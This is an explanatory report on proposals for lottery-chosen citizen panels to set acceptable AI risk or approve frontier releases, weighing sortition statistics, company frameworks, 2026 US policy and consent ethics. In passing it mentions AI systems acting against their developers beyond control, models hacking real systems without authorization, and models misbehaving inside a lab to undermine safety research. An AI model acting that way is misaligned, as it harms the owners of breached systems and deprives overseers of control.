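# Citizen panels chosen by lottery to set acceptable AI risk or approve frontier AI releases

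## The proposals and who decides now

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence on a public question, deliberate and give a verdict. Governments had convened almost 600 of them by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion, according to an OECD count cited by DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes such panels. Some scholars and campaigners now want panels to decide how much danger from artificial intelligence society should accept. Currently, a handful of companies and, increasingly, US government officials make that decision.

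A panel on AI could either set a risk criterion or sign off on individual model releases. A risk criterion is a limit set in advance, which others use to test later decisions. To take invented figures, a panel might rule that no developer may run more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing ten thousand deaths. Engineers and regulators would then work out whether a given system stays under that limit. For sign-off, a panel would look at a finished system, its test results and its safeguards, and decide whether the company may release it to the public. Setting a criterion is mostly a matter of values and might happen once every few years, while sign-off requires judging technical evidence against a deadline for each new release.

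Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. They write, program computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of their abilities are dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's regular grading of AI companies, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance. Catastrophic risk is the chance of far greater harm, on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The usual worries are that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, or that an AI system acts against its developers and they cannot stop it.

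People accept some risk when they fly, take medicines with side effects or live downstream of dams, because they want the benefits. Their risk tolerance is the highest level of risk they will accept for given benefits. A complete statement of risk tolerance includes a harm, a probability and a period of time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

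AI companies mostly use capability thresholds rather than limits on risk itself. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers required safeguards or a halt, such as a model being able to help a novice make a known pathogen. It doesn't specify how many deaths the company is willing to risk, or at what odds. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research group GovAI, treats limits on risk as more principled and capability thresholds as easier to use. Lay panel members can reasonably argue about odds and deaths, but setting a capability threshold requires knowing how a given ability leads to harm.

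The case for involving citizens is that experts can estimate the chance of a disaster, but their expertise does not settle what chance is worth taking. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that citizens' assemblies are suited to setting risk criteria because how much risk a society will bear is a question about collective purposes. It also argues that an assembly's slowness does little harm here, since the task rarely requires members to diagnose an urgent technical incident.

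### Choosing members by lottery

Sortition means choosing people by lottery, usually with an adjustment so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Organizers normally do it in two stages. They first send invitations to a large number of randomly drawn names or addresses, say 20,000. Commonly only a few percent accept. If 1,000 people do, each fills in a short form about traits such as age, sex, region and schooling, and the organizers then draw the final 100 members at random from the 1,000, within quotas for those traits. For example, if 18% of adults are over 70, people over 70 get 18 seats.

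How much can 100 people tell anyone about a country? If they were a simple random sample, the usual formula for the 95% margin of error would apply, where p is the share in favor and n the number of members:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 60 of 100 members vote in favor, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 0.096, about 10 points either way. Public support could plausibly be between 50% and 70%. A vote of 55 to 45 is compatible with public support of 45%, so it does not show which side the majority is on. A two-thirds vote is stronger evidence of majority support, with a range of roughly 58% to 76%. Halving the margin takes four times as many members, so a panel of 400 would still have a margin of about 5 points. A 100-member panel is too small to measure opinion within minority groups reliably, since a group that holds 15 of the seats and votes 60% in favor has a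 margin of 25 points.

Even this is generous, because the formula assumes that members make up their minds independently, and a panel is designed so that they don't. They hear the same experts, and a persuasive member can sway the others at a table. A second panel of equally typical people with different speakers might reach a different conclusion. At best, the vote estimates what the public would think if everyone had gone through the same process, which may be far from what people think now.

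The margin of error also doesn't account for the bias that arises when some people decline the invitation. If 40% of the public would reject a proposed level of risk and 60% would accept it, and the objectors are twice as likely to volunteer because the subject worries them, they make up 57% of the volunteers (0.8/1.4). A minority of the public is then a majority of the volunteers before anyone has heard any evidence. Quotas for age, sex and region correct this only to the extent that worry about AI varies with those traits. A bigger panel has a smaller margin of error but the same bias. Organizers can do better by asking about attitudes to AI on the sign-up form and choosing a panel whose answers match a good national survey, though this works only for the attitudes they ask about.

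### Who decides now

The company that built a model usually decides whether to release it. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and the safeguards they will add as their models grow more capable. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework, and it covers the company's own decisions about development and deployment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Companies can change these frameworks themselves. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

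The frameworks differ on what harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For malicious use, xAI sets its threshold at a hundred deaths or $1 billion. Google DeepMind refers to severe harm without defining it. Some statements of risk tolerance are not in any framework. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. Many people might agree with Altman, but Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that trade-off.

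A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give US officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which had been public for only days. Both models returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. In this report's terms it comes close to sign-off, with officials deciding on national security grounds.

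On September 29, 2026, the heads of the main AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord is voluntary, or "morally binding" in its own words. It gives the companies federal approval to meet regularly and set safety standards together, which they had said antitrust law prevented. The next morning, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, revealed an investigation of several signatories. Austin argues that the administration can now approve the cooperation it likes and threaten companies whose cooperation slows development. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

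OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They modeled it on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. Unlike that regulator, which Austin points out answers to a federal agency, the new body would answer to nobody. The labs would also agree among themselves on the limits on AI capability that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026.

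State laws in California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish a framework that describes their risk thresholds, but the developers choose those thresholds themselves. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is a far lower bar than in this report, where the term means mass death or loss of control. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) explains in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI". Companies that sign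 the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, and must justify them.

### Whether developers have asked the public

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve AI developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria, including whether the developer consults the public, or seeks guidance from regulators, when it sets its risk tolerance. Eleven of the twelve scored 0% on that criterion: Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on research and on information from industry forums, not for consulting the public. There was also little to consult the public about, because none of the twelve expressed its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability.

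These scores cover what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company could have consulted people without mentioning it there. Some frameworks have also changed since; the Anthropic version that SaferAI rated predates the 2026 rewrite. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute assessed nine companies, five of them also on SaferAI's list. Its entries on how each company sets a risk tolerance record no public consultation. The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had published no safety framework of their own. The institute's index has no separate indicator for consultation, so the lack of any record there is weaker evidence than SaferAI's zeros. Across the sixteen companies covered, neither rating records one that asked the public what level of risk it accepts.

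Developers have asked the public about other things, such as policy and how a model should behave. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for a model to follow, OpenAI funded experiments in democratic input, Meta ran community forums and Google DeepMind had its own project. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) is closer to the subject because it asked people which AI risks matter most. The participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. A ranking of concerns is useful to a regulator, but it is not enough to derive a risk criterion.

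### The proposals

Proposals for citizen panels differ most in how much power they would hand over. Ovadya and colleagues rank this in their Democracy Levels framework, which is modeled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. At L0, a company or government decides alone. At L1, a panel gives advice, which the authority can interpret as it pleases. At L2, the panel writes a complete decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules set beforehand. At L3, the panel's decision is binding if it is feasible and within the panel's remit. At L4, a binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, such as a company being about to deploy a new model. At L5, democratic bodies also control when and how such processes run.

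By this measure, the public exercises at AI companies reached L1 at most, and decisions about acceptable risk sit at L0. Ovadya and colleagues do not insist on a particular level. They think the moral case for giving up power is strongest where a decision harms or benefits third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the process. One of their examples is the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, and they mention in passing that a company might put its release decisions at L2. They also warn against moving up the levels too fast, since a binding vote by a badly informed or unrepresentative panel locks in a bad decision.

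There are four more specific proposals. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a national council. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes a global assembly, and Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes a set of parallel juries. A campaign in Britain demands binding assemblies there. Only the global and British assemblies would cover limits on risk, and none of the four proposals describes a panel that approves individual releases.

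| Proposal | Who sits | What they would decide | Risk limits | Sign-off on releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier | 100 people from across the US, for two-year terms | Which three model constitutions qualify for federal contracts | No | No |
| One Project | Citizen assemblies, from global to city level | Goals, red lines and unacceptable risks | Yes | No |
| Vergne | Parallel juries and a meta-jury | Findings on safety, the economy, rights and the global commons | Close: a safety jury with no stated powers | No |
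| British campaign | Citizens' assemblies in the UK | Rules on AI that the government must carry out | Yes, as safety standards | Not specified |

Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, has the most detailed proposal. Under it, a council of citizens would choose AI constitutions, the documents of values and rules that companies train models to follow. After a three-month briefing, the council would pick three from a pool submitted by AI labs, research organizations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. Labs could ignore the result but would lose federal contracts that require it. Within federal purchasing, this would give the council real power on a regular cycle, somewhere near L4. But that power would cover only a model's character, and catastrophic risk depends on other things too. A model can follow an excellent constitution and still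 be too dangerous to release if thieves can copy it and strip out its training. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would screen the candidate constitutions for undue risks and could call the council back when capabilities change. The agency would therefore make the judgment that a citizen risk panel would exist to make, and the council would choose among the constitutions the agency had passed.

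One Project, which campaigns for economic democracy, has made the proposal nearest to a panel that sets a risk criterion. Its Global AI Assembly would have a technical staff, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but citizen assemblies would decide which risks are unacceptable and which safeguards are non-negotiable. The staff would turn those decisions into enforceable standards and apply them as quickly as day-to-day work requires. For enforcement, One Project relies mainly on existing governments, through control of advanced chips, regulation and public shareholdings in AI companies. One Project doesn't specify how citizens would express an unacceptable risk. If they said only "no unacceptable risk of catastrophe", the experts would still have to choose the numerical limit. Calls for a global assembly on AI go back at least to a 2023 commentary in Fortune, and advocates include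 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

As evidence of demand, One Project cites a Blue Rose Research poll in which 66% of Americans supported citizen panels "helping set AI rules". Helping set rules is L1, and the poll does not show that people would accept a panel's decision as final.

Antoine Vergne wrote his proposal as a reply to *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays in which Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warn that the powerful will stop investing in people once machines can do the work. He thinks elections are too slow to respond. His juries would work in parallel on safety review, economic transition, rights and justice, and the global commons. A meta-jury would settle conflicts between them, and a public ledger would record every hearing, vote and expert brief. Vergne gives the safety review jury no power to stop anything,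 although it seems the natural body to approve AI releases. His main precedent, the French citizens' convention on climate of 2019–20, shows why that power matters. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals, and by his count France has put a little over 60% of them into policy. One Project describes the same recommendations as binding, but they can hardly have been if well over a third never became policy.

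The British campaign, Pull the Plug, has the simplest proposal and would give citizens the most power. It wants the government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI and implement their decisions, which would be L3. A similar petition, Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, would have citizens decide who develops the technology, for what purposes and to what safety standards. It cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within 30 years.

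Critics answered that binding assemblies could be a disaster, given how misinformed much of the public has been about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Defenders replied that an assembly, unlike an opinion poll, pays a small number of people to hear expert testimony in depth before they decide. This is a good reply to the charge of ignorance, but relying on expert testimony gives much of the power to whoever picks the experts, and experts are badly divided on catastrophic risk from AI.

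## Whether a panel can consent on the public's behalf

Supporters of binding panels have to explain why the votes of a hundred strangers should count for millions of people whom nobody asked. One explanation is consent. A surgeon may cut into a patient because the patient agreed, and on this view a developer may expose the public to danger if the public has agreed through a panel. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

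1. Exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them, unless something else justifies it.
2. Releasing some frontier models exposes people to such a risk.
3. Nobody can ask everyone who would bear the risk.
4. A well-informed sample, chosen by lottery, can consent for everyone else.
5. Therefore a developer may release a model that a panel has approved.

### When imposing a risk wrongs people

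An imposed risk is one that a party's action places on others who have not agreed to it. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick posed a question for anyone who believes in individual rights: if killing a woman violates her rights, how small a chance of killing her also violates them? Some risks must be permissible, because every driver slightly raises the odds that a pedestrian dies, and a right against all risk would forbid driving. Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that such a right would make human society impossible.

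The obvious fix is a cutoff, say one in a million, below which nobody has a complaint. Nozick doubted that believers in rights could justify one. They hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and if they set no minimum for harms, it is hard to see how they could set one for probabilities. *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy 1997) adds a problem that matters more for AI, which is that polluters could make any danger acceptable by spreading it over enough people. A man could dump a chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbor a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, or in a river, which gives a million people a one-in-a-million risk each. If the cutoff lies between those two risks, dumping in the river violates nobody's rights, although it kills one person on average and dumping in the pond kills 0.00001.

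McCarthy concludes that people have a right against every imposed risk, but that others may sometimes override it. He takes the idea of overriding from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did not think the right covered trivial risks. For example, a person who will die without a drug may take it from a neighbor who is on vacation, but then owes the neighbor compensation. Someone may override a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. A small benefit is enough to justify the risk from an ordinary drive. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting an injured person to the hospital, and in normal circumstances no amount of good justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

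Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, objects that this makes rights too easy to outweigh. Making toast carries a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbor, and it is odd to say that a wish for toast outweighs the neighbor's rights. Suppose a man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. The risk is one in 600,000, and no amount of fun could justify it. McCarthy's explanation is that the gunman intends the risk, while a driver only foresees the risk of driving. Smith replies with the case of a man who has a broken toaster and plays the same game because someone has offered him toast. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but he is hardly better than the first gunman. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot defend a release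 just by saying it doesn't want a catastrophe, because the benefits must also justify the risk to other people.

Hansson presumes that nobody may expose another person to risk, except as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Comparing total benefits with total risks is not enough, since that would let a factory poison its neighbors for the profit of people elsewhere. Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it is too strict, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's trip across town, though she does gain from a system in which everyone, including her, may drive. People also trade different kinds of risk, as when a man lives beside the factory that makes his cousin's medicine and the cousin lives beside the factory that makes the man's paint. Hansson requires the exchange to be fair because a lower class that bore most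 of a society's dangers might still be slightly better off than it would be outside that society.

Driving passes this test more easily than a frontier release does. Motorists endanger one another, but members of the public do not release frontier models that endanger developers in return. A developer would have to show that other benefits, such as new medicines, reach the people at risk, including those who never use the product. That may be possible. The first premise is therefore sound if it means that whoever imposes a serious risk owes each person exposed a justification, which can be either consent or a fair exchange.

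### Whether a release imposes such a risk

Some of the starkest warnings come from the industry. Anthropic tells investors in its stock market prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, puts it at more than 10% within the next decade (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the personal estimates are harder to explain that way.

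When Sam Altman said the world should accept some bad things happening, he was talking about hacks, scams and other misuse, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He expects the good uses to outweigh these by orders of magnitude. He would accept "bounded risks" but not "the really catastrophic risk". This is a risk tolerance of a sort, but it has no number. No developer can show that a powerful model has zero chance of causing a catastrophe, so someone at OpenAI must still decide what chance is low enough. Even for scams, Altman's reasoning is the kind that Hansson rejects. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam isn't compensated when AI makes someone else more productive.

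In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reject the warnings of existential risk from AI as speculative. They argue that technologists use this risk, along with talk of an arms race with China, to justify weaker safety standards for military systems. They wrote before 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and the Australian government. Those hacks are evidence that models can break into real systems without authorization, though killing everyone would require far more than that. But Khlaaf and West also think that unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure could kill soldiers and civilians, and they want democratic deliberation about how much harm to human life is acceptable. Their doubts therefore mostly reduce the risk in the second premise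 rather than remove it.

A bigger difficulty is that the 10% and 25% figures are for AI as a whole, while the premise is about a single release. If the total risk were 10% and one release contributed a thousandth of it, that release would carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows the true share, but it would be smaller if a rival were about to release an equally capable model anyway. Some of the danger also comes before any release. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research, and the company warns that misbehavior by models inside the company could undermine that work.

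### Asking everyone

A government could ask every adult in the country to approve a release by holding a referendum. This would be slow, but the main obstacle is getting everyone to agree. Hansson notes that if actual consent were required, any resident could veto her neighbor's car and the neighbor could veto her coal fire, until nobody could do anything. Even if 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people agreed to a release, 800,000 would still refuse.

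McCarthy holds that when the benefits are great enough to justify a risk, the person imposing it should normally seek consent but need not obtain it. She need not even seek it if that would be unduly onerous, as it often is with tiny risks to huge numbers of people. When the benefits are not great enough, she may impose the risk only with consent.

The argument that a panel can consent for the public has a problem whether or not the benefits justify a release. If they do, the developer does not need the panel's consent. If they don't, the difficulty of asking everyone is a reason to hold the model back, and it does not entitle a hundred people to consent for the rest. A panel would still be useful in the first case as an easy way to ask the public, and a developer that could have convened one cannot claim that asking was too hard.

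### What kind of consent a panel could give

Actual consent comes from the person exposed, and a panel can give it only for its own members.

Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their conduct. John Locke thought that anyone who uses a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying counts as agreement only if leaving is a real option. A chatbot user may tacitly accept the risk of bad advice, since she can avoid it by closing her account, but closing it would not protect her from an engineered pandemic.

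Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and thought it through. This kind of consent suits a panel best, because the panel's vote is evidence of what such people would agree to. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, nobody may make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Philosophers also disagree about what people would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) contrasts John Rawls with John Harsanyi, who both imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while Harsanyi thought they would maximize the average outcome, weighted by probability. Rawls's choosers would probably refuse a gamble that offered large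 gains and a small chance of extinction, while Harsanyi's might accept it. A panel is likely to include people of both temperaments, which is a good reason to ask them, but a split vote would show that informed people do not all agree.

Delegated consent comes from an agent whom the person has authorized, as when a patient names a relative to make medical decisions. People outside a panel have not chosen its members or instructed them, and have no means of dismissing them. Resembling the public does not authorize a panel to consent for it, just as a patient's twin cannot sign her surgical consent form merely because they usually think alike. A statute or a referendum could authorize a panel, much as the law authorizes criminal juries, but the authority would then come from the legislature or the voters, and the lottery would only be their way of using it. The panel's authority would also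 extend no further than theirs, which raises separate problems about foreigners and people not yet born.

Suppose a panel of 100 votes 70 to 30 for a release. If the sample is unbiased, most of an equally informed public would very probably agree, even allowing for the margin of error. But in a country of 50 million adults, about 15 million would probably refuse. Unlike people who refuse to join a drug trial, they would bear the risk anyway. Majority rule lets a group act when its members disagree, but it doesn't mean the minority has consented.

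Defenders of the vote can answer that neither outcome is neutral. If the model would speed up medical research, blocking it leaves some people to die of diseases it might have helped cure. This is a serious point, though on most theories of rights, endangering a person requires more justification than withholding a benefit from her. Requiring 80 or 90 votes would reduce the number of people overruled, but it would also give a veto to a small group, in which worried volunteers may be overrepresented.

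Organizers would do better to record why the 30 voted no. Some may think the experts have underestimated the danger, and later evidence could change their minds. Others may object that they would run the same risk as everyone else for much less benefit. Under Hansson's rule, this second objection remains valid however many people vote the other way, and the remedy is to offer better terms.

Even a panel's unanimous consent would not be enough to show that a risk is acceptable. Research ethics committees reject some medical trials as too dangerous, no matter how willing the volunteers are.

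### A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone

A release with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people poses a small, though not negligible, risk to each person. Hansson reports that the usual proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. Khlaaf and West cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis and who recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, which he compared to the accepted risks of routine living. One such release a year would just meet Starr's limit, even though the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 (8 billion × 1/10,000).

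Expected deaths hide something too. Compare this release with a pollutant that gives each of the 8 billion people a separate, independent 1-in-10,000 chance of dying:

| | Pollutant (separate risks) | AI release (one shared risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person dies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 9,999 in 10,000 |
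| Deaths if the harm occurs | About 800,000, give or take 2,000 | 8 billion |

Contractualists hold that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists generally compare objections one person at a time and do not add them up, so no number of headaches outweighs a death. They disagree about whether to judge a risk beforehand, by the chances each person faces, or afterward, by what actually happens to people.

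Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a risk by each person's prospects before the event. Suppose the release would also speed up medicine and cut everyone's risk of death by 2 in 10,000. Each person's prospects would then improve, so nobody would have an objection, and a cost-benefit analysis would give the same answer. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes this agreement as a worry about the approach, because it is unclear how judging by prospects differs from adding up costs and benefits.

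Cost-benefit analysis and comparing objections one against one can give different answers when the benefits are uneven. Suppose a release adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for each of 8 billion people, but lowers other risks of death by 1.5 in 10,000 for nine people in ten and does nothing for the tenth. On average it saves 1.08 million lives and causes 800,000 deaths, so cost-benefit analysis approves it. The one-against-one test rejects it, because a person who gets no benefit is worse off by 1 in 10,000, while each of the others is better off by only 0.5 in 10,000. A panel could use this test if its briefing broke down the benefits by group.

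Scanlon originally judged risky practices after the event, so that someone killed by one could object as strongly as if their death had been certain from the start. James complains that this makes most public policy hard to justify, since almost any large road program kills somebody. It also has a strange result here, because the pollutant is practically certain to leave victims with that objection, while the AI release will probably leave none. Contractualists who discount objections by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make them must conclude that the AI release is easier to justify, while those who refuse to discount them must forbid nearly everything.

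Others take a middle position. In 2008, James Lenman thought that contractualism was well suited to explaining why people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on them directly, though he found it hard to say what "directly" means. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. That avoids some of the odd results, but it does not by itself imply that 8 billion deaths are worse than one.

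It matters that everyone would die together partly because the usual defense of expected values fails in that case. Hansson accepts that planners who minimize expected road deaths will save lives, because there are so many accidents that luck averages out. Luck cannot average out across AI releases that risk extinction, because no releases would follow an extinction to make up for the loss. A hundred releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, carry a combined risk of about 1%.

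Compensation would be impossible too. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify allowing risky activities. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, or to enjoy the benefits that justified the risk, and future generations would never exist. A risk of "1 in 10,000 for each person" leaves out what is distinctive about this danger, so organizers should also show the panel figures for the whole population.

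### Other reasons to have a panel

A panel that cannot consent for the public may still be worth having, partly because a lottery is fair. It gives every adult the same chance of an invitation, and nobody can buy a seat or campaign for one. But in a country of 50 million adults, the chance of getting one of 100 seats is about one in 500,000, so almost nobody would ever serve. If there is going to be a panel, fairness supports choosing its members by lottery, but it is a poor reason to let so few people decide.

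Some supporters expect panels to judge better than companies or politicians. The classic argument for this is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each of 101 members independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. Panel members are far from independent, though, and a misleading briefing could push all of them below 50% at once. With extinction, nobody can check past verdicts against outcomes to learn whether members are above or below 50%. Arguing for panels because they judge better would also favor replacing them with anyone who judged better still.

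A stronger reason is freedom from arbitrary power. Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers hold that people are unfree when someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person behaves kindly. A company that alone decides whether to take a lethal risk has this power over everyone exposed, however careful it is. The Pentagon also had it when it designed nuclear command systems using secret values for an accidental strike and for failing to respond to an attack, an example Hansson gives.

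A panel can limit AI executives' power by refusing releases, which takes less authority than consenting to them. To block a release, members need only show that many informed citizens reject its terms, but approving it for the whole public would require them to speak for people who would have voted no. This is a reason to make a panel's approval necessary but not sufficient for a release. The panel would also need limits, such as a duty to publish its reasons and a body that could review them, or it would be unaccountable too.

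### Blind deference and elected legislatures

The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), argues that a binding panel requires the public to defer blindly. Members start out resembling the public, but hearing evidence and arguing are meant to change their views, and by the end they no longer think as the public does. If a panel of 100 splits 70 to 30, someone who was not there cannot tell which side she would have joined, and she has no control over either. According to polls that Austin cites, 63% of Americans favor pausing AI development and data center construction until safeguards are in place. If a panel approved a powerful new model, most of the country might have to accept the opposite of its own conclusion because a hundred people changed their minds during hearings it did not attend.

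Defenders of panels usually reply that people already defer to judges, doctors and members of parliament. Lafont answers that voters can dismiss politicians, and that judges and doctors work under rules that others can enforce. A better reply is to make the deference less blind by publishing the evidence and the reasons on both sides, though some of the evidence on frontier models will be secret. Another is to let the public make the final decision. Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. Lafont supports panels that inform public debate or challenge official policy, but she objects to letting them decide.

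Elected legislatures can claim that they already have the authority to set acceptable AI risk. Khlaaf and West write that Americans have largely set the safety limits for dangerous technologies through elected representatives, regulators and expert consensus. They endorse Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. Unlike panel members, legislators are elected by voters who can remove them, and they can pass laws, fund inspectors and punish companies that disobey. Legislators are no better able than a panel to consent on behalf of people who voted against them. But if a parliament may license a nuclear plant without unanimous consent, its authority rests on something else, such as elections, courts and legal rights, and doesn't have to be justified by consent.

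Defenders of panels respond that Congress has passed no law governing AI. In polls Austin cites, 57% of Americans favor immediate federal regulation and 86% favor independent safety standards even if they slow development. Khlaaf and West themselves complain about the industry's lobbying power. These are good reasons to distrust legislators' inaction, and a panel would be harder to lobby through donations because its members have no campaigns to fund. But a panel does not gain authority because Congress fails to use its own, so someone with power over the companies would have to grant it.

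The most defensible arrangement is for a legislature to create the panel by statute, define its task and keep the right to overrule it by a public vote, giving its reasons. This would be L2 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues. Voters could then hold legislators responsible. Legislators might be glad to let the panel take the blame for an unpopular approval, so the statute should also require them to vote on every release the panel approves.

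## Risks borne by people in other countries

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If an American panel approved a release that endangered everyone, it would expose nearly 8 billion people who had no chance of being invited to serve. A release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would cause 800,000 expected deaths, only about 32,000 of them American. If better medicine from the model saved 50,000 lives, all in the United States, a panel that counted only Americans would conclude that the release saves lives on balance, even though the expected deaths worldwide would be sixteen times the number of lives saved.

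Real benefits would be less lopsided than that, but still uneven. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the UN's scientific panel on AI found the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. People elsewhere can use the models only while the host country allows it. After the American government held back Fable 5 in June, several allied countries wanted reassurance that they would keep their access.

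### Who is entitled to a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what the group decides, so nobody can use the outcome to choose the group. He concluded that the group should include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything. This rule is unworkable for school budgets, but it closely matches who is at risk from a model that might kill everyone. It also covers people whom a refusal to approve the model would hurt, such as a patient in Kenya whom the model might have helped to cure.

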